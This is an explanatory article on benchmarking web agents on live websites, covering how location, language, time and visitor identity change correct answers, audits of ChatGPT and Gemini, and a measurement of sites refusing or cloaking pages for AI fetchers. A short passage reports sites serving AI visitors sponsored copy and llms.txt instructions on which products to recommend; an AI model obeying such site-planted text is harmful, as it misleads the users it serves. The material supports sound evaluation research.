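# Evaluating web agents on live sites when the correct answer depends on who visits and when

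## What a correct answer means when a page depends on its visitor

A web agent is an AI system that operates a browser or fetches web pages to carry out a user's request, such as finding a flight, filling in a form or looking up a shop's opening hours. It loads pages, clicks, types and scrolls until it has an answer or has finished the job. Researchers and companies compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and usually publish the share of tasks each agent completed.

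Five parts go into that figure. The task is the instruction that the agent receives. The harness is the software that connects the model to the browser, gives it tasks and records its actions. The environment is whatever websites the agent visits. The answer key holds the ground truth, which is the answer or end state that the evaluation counts as correct. The judge is the person, program or language model that decides whether a run succeeded. *An Illusion of Progress* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) defines the judge as a function that takes the task description, the agent's actions and the screenshots from the run, and returns "success" or "failure". These inputs don't include the place or date of the run unless a screenshot happens to show them.

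Evaluators can test web agents in three kinds of environment. The live web consists of real public websites that the evaluator doesn't control. A snapshot is a set of real pages saved as one visitor saw them. A replica is a working imitation of a website that the evaluator hosts and can reset.

Four benchmarks come up often in this field. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao et al., 2024) has 643 tasks on 15 live sites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu et al., 2023) contains saved pages from 137 real sites and the actions that paid workers took to complete 2,350 tasks. Online-Mind2Web (Xue et al.), drawn largely from Mind2Web's tasks, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023) has 812 tasks on replicas of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store's management system.

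### What a site can read from a visit

A browser sends a lot of information before it shows anything. W3C's *Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications* (2025), guidance from the web's main standards body, divides what a site can observe into passive and active kinds. The passive kind arrives with the request and consists of the IP address and other network details, cookies, and request headers such as User-Agent, which typically names the browser, its version and the operating system. To get the active kind, the site runs code in the browser and observes things like the window size, the installed fonts and how the machine draws graphics.

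A site can change its page based on what it learns about the visitor. An IP address gives a rough location, and *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), an audit and revision of the WebVoyager tasks, reports that, depending on location, ESPN may show or hide a sport on its homepage, Amazon may switch language, and a visitor in the European Union may have to deal with a cookie-consent banner first. The address also reveals what kind of network the visitor is using. *Where You Are Changes What You Get* (Chouaki, Agarwal and Siby, 2026) compared visits to the same sites from local connections in five countries and through VPNs (services that relay traffic through another address). Most sites behaved differently over a VPN in at least one country.

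Browsers send the visitor's language preference in the Accept-Language header. MDN's *Content negotiation* explains that a server can keep several versions of a page at one address and use that header to choose among them, and that some servers also use the User-Agent header. Cookies and logins link a visit to earlier visits and to a customer record. A Consumer Reports investigation found that Instacart, a grocery delivery app, used AI-enabled software to group its customers and charge them different prices for the same products. A site can also vary a page by time without any information from the visitor, because the server has its own clock.

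This list is open-ended. W3C's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*, an older version of the web's basic protocol, lets a server vary its response on "any aspect of the request", including information outside the headers. The server can list some of what it used to choose a version of the page in a response header called Vary, and saving that header has no downside for an evaluator. But Vary would not show changes that scripts make to the page after it arrives.

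The *observer* is everything about a visit that a site can react to: location, network, client software, language, account, history and time. Two people at the same desk are different observers if only one has logged in. An agent running in a company's data centre is a different observer from the person it works for, even when it uses that person's account.

### The answer as a function

*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) addresses a simpler form of this problem in question answering. It defines the answer to a question relative to a context, which is either a time or a place, and calls a question context-dependent if its answer differs between two contexts. For example, the answer to "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014, and "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?" has different answers in Tokyo and Shanghai. Zhang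 and Choi found that roughly 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used question set, are context-dependent.

For web agents the context has to grow into the whole observer. Time belongs to the observer too, but it is worth writing separately, since an evaluator can hold the location, the browser and the account steady while the date still moves:

a = f(q, o, t)

Here q is the question, o is everything about the observer except the time of the visit, t is that time, and a is the answer a careful person would read off the site under those conditions. f is not strictly a function, because servers also vary their responses at random. Chouaki and colleagues therefore visited every address three times in a row with fresh browser profiles and counted a behaviour only if it appeared all three times.

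An ordinary answer key has one entry per question and no columns for o and t. Yet whoever wrote the entry was somewhere, on some date, with some browser. Call those conditions o₁ and t₁, and call the conditions of the agent's run o₂ and t₂. Comparing the agent's answer with the key is then fair only if

f(q, o₁, t₁) = f(q, o₂, t₂)

and when nobody wrote down o₁ and t₁, nobody can check. Zhang and Choi describe how this comes about. Annotators who meet a time-dependent question simply give the current answer, and no one disagrees, so the date slips into the key unnoticed. With place-dependent questions annotators can't settle which place the question assumes, and they often reject the question as ambiguous.

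Web benchmarks often don't state which visitor their answers assume. Deng and colleagues chose their sites by popularity in the United States, which suggests an American visitor. Reports of results often omit the agent's location as well. Of eleven published WebVoyager results that Akkil and colleagues tabulated, three came with a location for the run, two in India and one in the United States.

One remedy is to write the context into the question. Zhang and Choi add phrases such as "as of 2017" or "in Tokyo", and one WebVoyager task is to find the nearest Apple pickup point "next to zip code 90038". This specifies which place the question is about but doesn't change where the browser is, so a visitor from Germany might still land on a German version of the shop, where an American zip code is no use.

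He et al. labelled an answer in their key "Golden" if they could list all the acceptable responses and expected them to stay stable in the short term. They labelled it "Possible" if the task was open-ended, had too many right answers to list, or asked for something that changes, like a ticket price. Only 22.3% of the tasks got a Golden answer, and the answers for the rest are closer to examples of a correct response than to definitions of one.

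### When the answer should depend on the user

Someone who asks for "a plumber near me" wants an answer that depends on their location. An answer key that names one plumber would be wrong for nearly everybody, so the evaluator needs either a rule for checking answers or a separate entry for each visitor.

Some benchmarks deliberately include tasks whose correct answer depends on the user. *PersonaTrail* (2026) includes the task "Find an article in my area of interest", where the agent must infer the area from the user's earlier browsing sessions. *AdaptArena* (2026) gives its simulated users traits such as a home county, a favourite brand or a preference for wish lists over carts, and scores the agent against those traits. WebArena includes a question about when "I" last bought shampoo, which an agent can answer only from that user's order history. In all three, the task specifies the user,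 and the evaluator wrote the answer key for that user.

Other variation in a page is a nuisance because it doesn't change the correct answer. A user in Ohio and a user in Frankfurt who ask for the earnings figure in a company's press release want the same number, even if one of them has to get past a banner or a translated menu to reach it.

When a site charges visitors different prices, the difference can be part of the correct answer or noise, depending on what the price is for. A person about to book a room wants the price the site will charge them, but an evaluator ranking two agents wants both to face the same price. The evaluator has to decide how to treat the difference before writing the answer key.

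"Open now" raises the same difficulty. Akkil and colleagues took a WebVoyager task about locksmiths "open now" in Texas City and changed it to locksmiths open at 10.00 AM. That makes runs at different hours more comparable, at the cost of no longer testing whether the agent can work out what "now" means for its user. (The new wording still names no day, so a Sunday run may come out differently.)

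### Four ways a mismatch shows

When the answer key and the agent's run come from different observers or dates, the judge may mark a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, the agent may be unable to reach the page, or the task may become harder or easier while its answer stays the same. A single invented hotel can illustrate all four problems, and an example in which the price depends on the visitor is realistic enough. KALW's *San Francisco Supervisors delay support for a state surveillance pricing ban* (2026) recounts a finding by the news site SFGATE that Booking.com showed shoppers in San Francisco a price $500 a night higher than it showed shoppers in Phoenix for the same room on the same dates.

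Suppose an annotator at home in Columbus, Ohio, writes the task "Find the price of a double room at this Chicago hotel for the night of 14 November" in March. The page shows $180 before tax, and the annotator enters 180 in the answer key. In October, a team runs an agent on the task from a data centre in Frankfurt, where the page shows €205 including tax.

The agent reports €205. Anyone sitting in Frankfurt would agree, and the judge, holding a key that says 180, records a failure. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured the part of this error that comes from time alone, in five older question-answering benchmarks. One of them still had China as the most populous country, so a model that answered India lost the point. Jiang and colleagues counted how often a model's answer matched the current fact and differed from the key:

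misleading rate = (answers that match the current fact but not the key) ÷ (all time-sensitive questions)

Across eight models, the rate ranged from about 8% to 24%. The models answered questions without browsing, and the current facts came from an automatic search that human checkers found about 90% accurate. These figures show that the error is common in old answer keys, but they don't measure its rate for web agents, where place and account also vary.

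Suppose the agent mistakenly reports the price of a single room, which in October happens to be €180. For some WebArena tasks, Zhou and colleagues use a scoring rule that gives full marks to any answer containing the key's text. Under such a rule, "€180" passes. A model can also pass by repeating outdated information from its training, if the key is equally out of date.

Jiang and colleagues indirectly measure how outdated answer keys reward outdated answers by subtracting the share of answers that match the key from the share that match current facts. Answers that match both cancel out, which leaves the misleading rate (current answers marked wrong) minus the rate of outdated answers marked right. A negative difference means that more outdated answers were marked right than current answers were marked wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, the difference on BoolQ's yes/no questions fell from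 +2.67 to −12.22 percentage points when the model also received the benchmark's old supporting passages. A web agent that reads an old page is in much the same position.

In a third version of the October run, the hotel site responds to the data-centre address with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated visitors. For this observer, f(q, o, t) has no value, although the key still lists one. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, found real cases when they re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In AssistantBench, whose tasks use the open web, 5 of the 23 failures they checked were broken tasks. In one, a search for a restaurant ran into an error on DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA on Google.

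Over all 150 runs, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong: 10.7% were good results that the checker rejected, and 4.7% were broken tasks. Only some of these errors came from a difference between observers, since several of the checkers were too rigid. Because Dong and colleagues audited only failures, their results can't show how often a benchmark passes a wrong answer.

Finally, suppose the hotel charges everyone $180 all year, so that the key is right. The two runs still differ in the steps they require. In March the annotator had to click the calendar forward eight months to reach November, while in October the agent clicks once. But the agent in Frankfurt also has to dismiss a consent banner and perhaps read a page in German. Akkil and colleagues cite both distant dates and regional banners as reasons why scores from different runs are hard to compare. It is unclear whether the Frankfurt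 run is harder overall. Finding out would require a record of the steps in each run, because checking answers against the key doesn't measure difficulty.

Akkil and colleagues fill in each task's dates when the run starts, always the same number of days ahead, and recommend an American IP address for every run. This keeps the difficulty roughly constant from month to month. But the price of a night's stay changes with the date, so the annotator in Ohio can no longer write 180 in the answer key.

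## Measuring and fixing the effect of location

To check whether location spoiled a run, an evaluator can load the same page from Columbus and from Frankfurt and compare the two copies. They will often differ, but two copies loaded in Columbus at the same moment may differ too, because sites spread visitors over several data centres and show some of them experimental versions. The evaluator therefore also needs to compare two visits by the same observer from the same place. The amount by which those visits differ is the noise baseline, and only a difference beyond it can count as an effect of location.

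### Two visits from the same place

This design comes from research on search engines. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), which extends a 2013 conference paper, examines how far Google and Bing tailor their results to the person searching. To reduce noise, the researchers had every account send the same query at the same moment, to the same server address, from neighbouring network addresses. They also waited 11 minutes between queries, because one Google search could influence the next for about ten minutes. For example, someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop "urban outfitters" got the shop's Hawaiian branches along with the Boston one.

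To measure the remaining noise, they added a control account to each experiment with exactly the same settings as one of the accounts under test, so any difference between the two had to be noise. In the location experiment, accounts sent their searches through machines in ten US states, with the two matched accounts in Massachusetts. On Google, lists from different states typically differed by one result, clearly more than the matched accounts' lists did.

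In *Location, Location, Location* (2015), Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues sent 240 queries to Google from 59 places in the United States. They sent each query twice at the same time from each place, so that differences between the two sets of results would measure noise. Searches for local things like "bank" or "school" were both the noisiest and the most dependent on place. After subtracting the noise, they found that 18–34% of the results for these searches still varied with location. For politicians' names and controversial topics, the difference between places was so close to the noise that they could hardly attribute it to location. A noise baseline measured on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to the noise on another kind.

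The same problem arises outside search. Chouaki and colleagues compared the third-party scripts that 10,000 popular sites load in five countries. In the raw comparison, about 40% varied between countries, but 15–23% of sites also loaded a different set of scripts from one visit to the next within a single country. When the researchers kept only the sites that behaved identically on every visit, the variation between countries fell to 20–26%. These percentages don't carry over to answers, because an agent wouldn't read the scripts as text. Dropping unstable pages is simpler than subtracting an average, but in a web-agent benchmark it would remove many of the local tasks, which are probably the ones that location affects most.

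### The 2026 audit of ChatGPT and Gemini

AI systems that search the web add noise of their own, since the model may write different searches and a different answer each time. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, applied the twin design to ChatGPT and Gemini in October 2026. They wrote 300 questions, none of which names a place:

- 100 "near me" questions, such as "best plumber near me"
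- 100 place-dependent questions, whose answer varies with local prices, laws, providers or weather, such as "how much is sales tax on a car"
- 100 questions that aren't local, such as "best robot vacuum"

Chen and Koudas sent every question to ChatGPT with each of 19 declared locations and with none. A declared location is a setting that an application passes to the model, whatever network the application is on. Fifteen of the locations were US cities, and the others were London, Toronto, Sydney and Dublin. They then sent the questions, without a declared location, to ChatGPT and Gemini from five network locations: their own connection in Canada and VPN exits in New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They made every request twice and collected 31,200 answers.

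To compare two answers, they took the set of websites that each one cited and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of sites in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The localization index compares the overlap of twins with the overlap between places:

localization index = (mean J of twins) − (mean J between places)

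Chen and Koudas computed this for each question and averaged over the questions. Zero means that location had no effect beyond the noise.

Suppose someone asks for a plumber twice from Boise and twice from New York, and each answer cites four sites, labelled here with letters.

| Request | Sites cited |
|---|---|
| Boise, first | A, B, C, D |
| Boise, repeat | A, B, C, E |
| New York, first | A, B, F, G |
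| New York, repeat | A, B, F, H |

The Boise twins share three of five sites, so their overlap is 3/5 = 0.60. The New York twins also overlap by 0.60. The first Boise and first New York answers share two of six sites, an overlap of 0.33, and so do the two repeats. The localization index is 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27.

Without the repeats, an evaluator would see an overlap of 0.33 and attribute all of the missing 0.67 to location, even though two requests from the same city overlap by only 0.60. Asking more questions wouldn't help, because random changes to two similar lists nearly always reduce their overlap, so they don't cancel out as the sample grows, as random errors in an average score tend to.

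The audit's main results, as localization indices of the cited sites, were:

| Comparison | Near me | Place-dependent | Not local |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, two declared US cities | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT, declared cities in two countries | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT, networks in two countries | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini, networks in two countries | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini, same network three days apart | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

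The last row is a check for drift. The sessions in different countries also took place at different times, so Chen and Koudas measured again from their Canadian connection after three days to see how much the results changed with time alone, and found little change. The London and Sydney sessions, which were half an hour apart, differed as much as those from any other pair of countries.

ChatGPT used the declared location, down to the city, and its sources didn't change with the network. Gemini instead used the country of the network. Its index between New York and Los Angeles was 0.00, and declared coordinates had no effect on it in a pilot. If a team in Toronto compared the two systems without setting a location, it would therefore get Gemini's results for a Canadian user and ChatGPT's results for an unspecified American user.

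Leaving the location unset can also make an agent appear to fail. ChatGPT answered 63% of near-me questions by asking for a ZIP code or city when no location was declared, compared with 4% when one was. A judge could easily mark such a reply as an incomplete task.

Evaluators can't rule out an effect of location just by reading the searches that a model writes. ChatGPT named the place in all its searches for near-me questions and in 48% of its searches for place-dependent questions. But even when the searches for two answers named no place, the answers' sources differed with an index of 0.17, so the search service behind the model must also have used the declared location. ChatGPT cited Oregon State University's gardening advice to a user in Boise who asked when to plant tomatoes.

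The localization index can understate a large change because it can't exceed the overlap between twins. Chen and Koudas also compared the businesses and products that ChatGPT recommended in near-me answers. Two identical requests shared only 23% of these names, and requests with different declared locations shared 4%. The difference is only 0.19, even though changing the location removed most of the overlap. Anyone reporting the index should also report the twin overlap.

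The audit queried small models in English through the companies' APIs. A check with a full-size ChatGPT model on 60 questions found slightly stronger effects, but the audit did not check a full-size Gemini model. The VPN exits had data-centre addresses, so Gemini might locate someone on a home connection more precisely.

### Language is a separate setting

A user's language often goes with their location, but an evaluator can set the two independently. In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, Żatuchin (2026) varied the language of the question and the exit IP, the address from which a visitor's traffic reaches a site. Over two days in August 2026, he collected 234 answers from ChatGPT's logged-out website and OpenAI's API, with six identical runs for each combination. The website runs came from Germany, Norway, Türkiye and Estonia. He concludes that measurements of how visible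 brands are in AI answers must take account of language. He heads a company that sells such measurements, an interest he declares in the paper.

When asked in English for accounting software for freelancers, ChatGPT named no local product in any of 12 runs from Tallinn and Istanbul, but it named one every time when asked in Estonian or Turkish from the same cities. Which country's products it treated as local depended on location. Asked in Turkish from Berlin, it answered in Turkish and recommended German products such as Lexware. For project management software, it named the same kind of global products in every language and country. The study asked only one question per category, so it shows that language can have a very large effect but not how common that effect is.

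Żatuchin's results seem to contradict the audit by Chen and Koudas, in which the network did not affect ChatGPT's answers. This is probably because Chen and Koudas used the API, while Żatuchin's runs from different countries went through the website in a browser. If so, a score obtained through an API may not describe what a person in the same city gets from the website.

Żatuchin also found that ChatGPT's top recommendation changed within six identical runs for four of six questions. Even six runs can miss instability, because a product that comes first 90% of the time has about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of coming first in all six. Two requests per question were enough for Chen and Koudas because they averaged over 300 questions, but two wouldn't be enough to decide whether a single task depends on location.

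Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, varied language and location on a larger scale. They turned 1,901 news events from nine countries into questions and put them to three search engines and four language models with web search. They simulated four kinds of user:

| User | Location | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Local | country of the event | local |
| Tourist | country of the event | English |
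| Diaspora | United States | local |
| Foreigner | United States | English |

For locals, 41.3% of the search engines' news sources were domestic, and the language models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. For the other three kinds of user, whether the language models' share was higher or lower depended on the model. An evaluator who tested only in English from the United States would have missed the consistent shortfall for locals. Perplexity did not appear to respond to the user's location at all, so setting a location may have no effect. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

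Kerche and colleagues made 49,207 requests, so they can't have repeated every one. This matters less here than in the ChatGPT and Gemini audit, because random variation biases a measure of overlap but not an average share.

### How far location moves a score

These studies measured sources and recommendations, and a web agent might cite different sources and still give the right answer. There is less evidence about success rates, though they could plausibly change with the regional differences that Akkil and colleagues describe in ESPN's homepage, Amazon's language and European consent banners. A task about the NHL, the North American ice hockey league, might take one click where ESPN's homepage shows the league but require a search where it doesn't. Akkil and colleagues don't measure how much any of these differences lowers the success rate.

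*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared an agent's scores on 104 live-site tasks across three countries. The agent, built on GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, completed 16.5% of the tasks when run from the United States, 8.65% from the United Kingdom and 21.2% from Singapore. Three American runs had a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, which gives a baseline for noise. The British score is almost four standard deviations below the American one, so something about the British run probably halved the agent's success rate. Singapore's lead is less convincing, because switching from Chrome to Firefox in the United States raised the score to 20.2%.

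Pan and colleagues report no spread for the British and Singaporean runs and don't explain the British result. Their scoring method may partly explain it, because it checks, where possible, whether the agent reached particular web addresses. If a site redirected British visitors to its .co.uk version, an agent could complete the task there and still fail the check.

To get the American IP address that Akkil and colleagues recommend, an evaluator elsewhere can use a VPN or a cloud server in the United States. A VPN changes more than the apparent location, though, and how much more depends on the country. In a test by Chouaki and colleagues, the median site made 214 network requests over a local American connection and 217 over an American VPN. In India the figures were 120 and 375. On this measure, a VPN is a much better substitute for a local connection in the United States than in India.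 (Network addresses also affect whether a site serves the agent at all, which is the subject of the next section.)

### Setting the location and checking it

The evaluator should choose a specific city, not just a country. In Chen and Koudas's audit, ChatGPT's sources for "near me" queries differed about as much between cities less than 1,000 km apart as between cities more than 3,000 km apart, so the evaluator should not substitute a nearby city for the intended one.

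The next step is to set that city on every channel that could reveal a location, because different systems read different ones:

| Channel | How to set it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Use a machine or VPN exit in the city | Open an address-lookup page in the agent's browser |
| Browser coordinates | Override the browser's location function | Read the coordinates back with a script |
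| Language | Set the browser's preferred language and write the task in the intended language | Look at the language of the pages that load |
| Time zone | Set it in the browser | Read the browser's local time |
| Declared location | Fill in the location setting of the model's search tool | Ask a near-me question and see which city the answer assumes |

Browser coordinates can affect results more than the network address does, but they are easy to forget to set. Kliman-Silver and colleagues sent Google identical queries with the same coordinates from 50 machines across the United States, and 94% of the results were identical. An agent that uses both a browser and its provider's search tool may need its location set separately in each, because the search tool may not use the browser's network.

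The checks have to run inside the agent's browser, because a VPN on the evaluator's laptop doesn't change the apparent location of a browser running on a cloud server. Żatuchin confirmed each exit address with a lookup service, but this can still mislead because the target site may use a different location database. When Hannák and colleagues rented 22 machines in Amazon's Virginia data centre, Google gave nine of them British results, probably because its records placed those addresses in the United Kingdom. Checking any location the target site displays, such as a delivery region or nearest branch, can therefore help.

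The evaluator can then run the tasks, or a random sample of them, twice from the chosen city and twice from a second place. Alternating between the two places keeps the evaluator from mistaking a change in the websites for an effect of location. If the score differs no more between places than between repeat runs from the same place, the evaluator can report that they detected no effect of location, along with how much the score varied between repeats. With a small sample, they could still miss a moderate effect.

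The record of each run should include:

- the city and country
- the type of connection (home, VPN or data centre)
- the browser's coordinates, language and time zone
- the declared location, or the fact that there was none
- the start and end times
- the results of the checks

### One country or several

Running every agent from one fixed city is better for ranking them, provided the evaluator has set the location on every channel. The agents then see roughly the same pages, and the evaluator can grade them with one answer key. The score measures how the agents perform for a user in that city.

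Sampling several places supports a broader claim but requires more runs. Testing each task twice in three places takes six runs, and any task whose answer depends on location needs a separate answer for each place. For near-me tasks, even a large sample of places misses many businesses. Chen and Koudas pooled the businesses that ChatGPT recommended across 15 US cities. One city accounted for 9% of them, five cities for 36% and ten for 69%, with no sign of levelling off.

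A workable compromise is to rank agents by running them all from one city, then rerun a sample of the tasks from the other countries where the agents' users live. The evaluator should report each country's score separately, because an average can hide differences between countries. The three scores from Pan and colleagues average about 15%, close to the American result, although the agent did only half as well from the United Kingdom as from the United States.

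## Sites that refuse agents or show them different pages

An agent can run from the right city and still not receive the page its user would see. The site may detect that the visitor is software and refuse it, or send it a different version of the page. Measuring how often this happens requires separating the effect of being an agent from the effects of network, software and ordinary changes between visits. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) reports such a measurement, made in October 2026 on a list of the 10,000 most popular websites with a system called PARALLAX. Cloaking means showing different visitors different content at the same address.

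### How PARALLAX works

Each visit in PARALLAX has three settings: the name the visitor gives in its User-Agent header, the software that fetches the page, and the network. Chen and colleagues changed only the name and kept the software and network fixed. They used Chrome as the reference and compared 15 other names with it, including ChatGPT-User (used by OpenAI's software when it opens a page at a ChatGPT user's request), GPTBot (OpenAI's crawler for training data), Googlebot (Google's crawler), Firefox, and a research bot name that belongs to no known company.

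For each page, PARALLAX makes 18 visits within a minute or two:

1. It opens the page as Chrome.
2. It opens the page as each of the 15 other visitors, in random order, and adds another Chrome visit at a random point among them.
3. It opens the page as Chrome a last time.
4. It drops the page if any of the three Chrome visits failed.

The first and last Chrome visits provide the noise baseline, as the twin requests did in the location studies. The middle Chrome visit tests the method. The site should treat all three visits the same, so any difference PARALLAX reports for the middle one is a false alarm.

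A refusal is an error, a block page, a CAPTCHA or 25 seconds of silence on a page that all three Chrome visits could load. For pages that do load, PARALLAX compares the main text. It splits each copy into all its runs of five consecutive words and calculates a difference δ, which is one minus the Jaccard index of the two sets of runs. The displacement of a copy p, fetched under the name being tested, is

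Δ = min(δ(r₁, p), δ(r₂, p)) − δ(r₁, r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the first and last Chrome copies. Taking the minimum compares p with whichever Chrome copy it resembles more, so a headline that changed halfway through the sequence doesn't count against it.

Suppose a hotel's page has a rotating list of offers. The first and last Chrome copies contain 500 different runs of words between them and share 450, so δ(r₁, r₂) = 1 − 450/500 = 0.10. The copy sent to ChatGPT-User differs from the first Chrome copy by 0.32 and from the last by 0.25, so its displacement is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. The middle Chrome copy differs from the other two by 0.09 and 0.12, so its displacement is 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01. The threshold in the main run was 0.05, so PARALLAX would flag the ChatGPT-User copy and pass the middle Chrome copy.

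A new paragraph on a long page hardly changes Δ, so PARALLAX also counts the words in sentences that appear in neither Chrome copy. It then subtracts the number of words that the page adds by itself between visits.

Chen and colleagues set both thresholds on half of the sites so that the middle Chrome visit would trigger a flag on at most 1% of them. On the other half, those thresholds gave a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. A plain comparison with the first Chrome copy would have flagged 7.2% of sites for the middle Chrome visit and 7.7–8.9% for the AI names, so most of the apparent cloaking would have been ordinary change. Chen and colleagues also planted changes in their own test pages to see how many PARALLAX would miss. It found 97% of them, but only 42% of the small deletions.

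### One site in five refuses ChatGPT-User

After removing addresses that don't serve ordinary pages and merging duplicates, Chen and colleagues had 4,705 sites. ChatGPT-User received the same page as Chrome on 74% of them, a changed page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. These are the rates for some of the names, measured from a university network:

| Name given | Sites refusing (%) | Sites changing the page (%) |
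|---|---|---|
| Chrome, middle visit | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Firefox | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Claude-User | 17.7 | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| Googlebot | 21.6 | 5.3 |
| GPTBot | 26.2 | 4.3 |

Switching from one browser's name to another makes almost no difference, as the Firefox row shows. Sites refused the unknown bot about a quarter as often as ChatGPT-User, so they were mostly reacting to the particular name rather than to bots in general. But they refused Googlebot just as often as ChatGPT-User, so AI names aren't a special case.

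All of these visitors were imitations, which probably explains most of the refusals. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish the network addresses their software uses, so a site can check whether a visitor is what it claims to be. Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's real fetcher to open 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. It received 77% of them and declined to open another 14% because of opt-outs such as robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated visitors may open. Sites blocked only 2%. The 21% is therefore closer to the rate for unverified software using ChatGPT's name than to the rate ChatGPT's users experience, although nobody ran the same check on OpenAI's fetcher.

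Site owners often let a content delivery network, a company that delivers a site's pages and filters its traffic, decide which agents to refuse. Two of these companies, Cloudflare and Akamai, serve 49% of the sites in the study and account for 75% of the refusals. Sites behind Cloudflare refused ChatGPT-User 27% of the time and the unknown bot 0.9% of the time. Sites behind Akamai refused them 45% and 32% of the time, respectively. If either company changed its default settings, benchmark scores could shift overnight on hundreds of sites.

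An evaluator can't predict refusals by reading robots.txt. In 88% of the cases where a site refused one of the AI companies' on-demand fetchers, its robots.txt file had not excluded that fetcher. The type of site is a better guide. Travel sites refused these fetchers 37% of the time and shops 29%, compared with 12% for software and documentation sites. These higher rates are a problem for web-agent benchmarks, which rely heavily on shopping and booking. Less popular sites refused less often, with a rate of 8–11% among those ranked between 10,000 and one million.

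### Network and software

ChatGPT-User's refusal rate was 21% from the university network, 16% from a home connection and 12% from a data centre in Australia. The lower data-centre rate does not mean that data centres are the best place to run agents, because PARALLAX counts a site only if it serves Chrome on the same network, so a site that turns away everyone from a data centre is excluded from that rate. The home and data-centre runs also covered only homepages, whereas the university run added up to two inner pages per site.

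The main run used a simple program that downloads pages without running their scripts. Most web agents drive a full browser, so a smaller test on 1,028 sites is more relevant to them. On sites that served a full Chrome browser on the university network, the simple program was refused 10.4% of the time even when it gave Chrome's name, and a version of Chrome that runs without a window was refused 12.9% of the time. A full browser that gave the name ChatGPT-User was refused 19.3% of the time. The software and the name therefore both affect refusals, and the name matters even for a full browser.

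### Changed pages and text written for agents

Sites changed the page for visitors with AI names 3.2–4.6% of the time and for the unknown bot 2.9% of the time, so at most 1.7 percentage points are specific to AI. Many of the other changes are harmless, such as a shorter layout for any visitor that isn't a browser.

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes how a site could also use cloaking to manipulate an agent, but Chen and colleagues found little sign of this. Only four sites sent agents, but not Chrome, text addressed to AI systems. Three sent documentation or notes for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent every AI visitor a page with a bank's sponsored copy, which neither browsers nor Googlebot received.

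Text aimed at AI systems is more often published openly than hidden. About 17% of the 6,648 addresses that returned a page publish an llms.txt file, which describes the site for language models. On about 70 sites, the file includes instructions on how to describe the site or which products to recommend. Models' answers agreed with such an instruction 56.9% of the time when it was left in the file and 50.0% of the time when the researchers removed it.

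Chen and colleagues tested how much a different page matters by having six open models summarise pages and answer a question about them, once from Chrome's copy and once from the agent's copy. Another model judged whether a user would get materially different information. Two Chrome copies of the same page led to different answers up to 25% of the time. Beyond that noise, a block page changed the answer in a further 83–100% of cases, a shortened page in 61–78% and a replaced page in 31–60%, depending on the model. The effect on a web agent's answers is probably smaller, because an agent that meets a refusal can look elsewhere, while these models saw only one page.

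The study covers only one week, and its visitors never logged in, searched or filled in a form. It also compares only text, and its thresholds are too coarse to catch a changed price. Changing one number in the middle of a 500-word page alters five of the 496 runs of words and produces a displacement of about 0.02, well under the threshold. A hotel that quoted agents €205 and everyone else €180 would therefore count among the 74% of sites that serve the same page.

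### What refusals do to a benchmark

Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, had to deal with refusals when they tested small web agents on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. They cut WebVoyager from 643 tasks to 536 for three separate reasons:

| Reason | Tasks removed |
|---|---|
| Already on another team's list of impossible tasks | 48 |
| Cambridge Dictionary blocked the researchers' network | 43 |
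| The team had run the task with out-of-date wording | 16 |

In two full runs, 93% of the attempts on Cambridge Dictionary ended with the agent reporting a security check, compared with at most 2.4% on any other WebVoyager site.

For Online-Mind2Web, sites were removed if at least half of the attempts on them ended in a reported block. This removed nine sites with 20 tasks, leaving 280 of the 300 tasks. The evidence for removing the smaller sites is thin, since six of the nine had only one task, and the science news site phys.org was removed because one of two attempts was blocked.

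One of their agents ran on both the full and the reduced sets. Its score rose from 60.3% to 69.2% on WebVoyager, but only from 25.7% to 26.1% on Online-Mind2Web. The WebVoyager score rose more because the agent had solved only 17 of the 107 tasks removed from that set, far below its usual rate. Judging from its Online-Mind2Web scores, it had solved 4 of the 20 tasks removed there, which is close to its rate on the rest.

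Pham-Dinh and colleagues don't say how much of the WebVoyager gain came from the network block alone. If the agent failed all 43 dictionary tasks, removing only those tasks would have raised its score to about 64.7%, an increase of roughly half the total gain.

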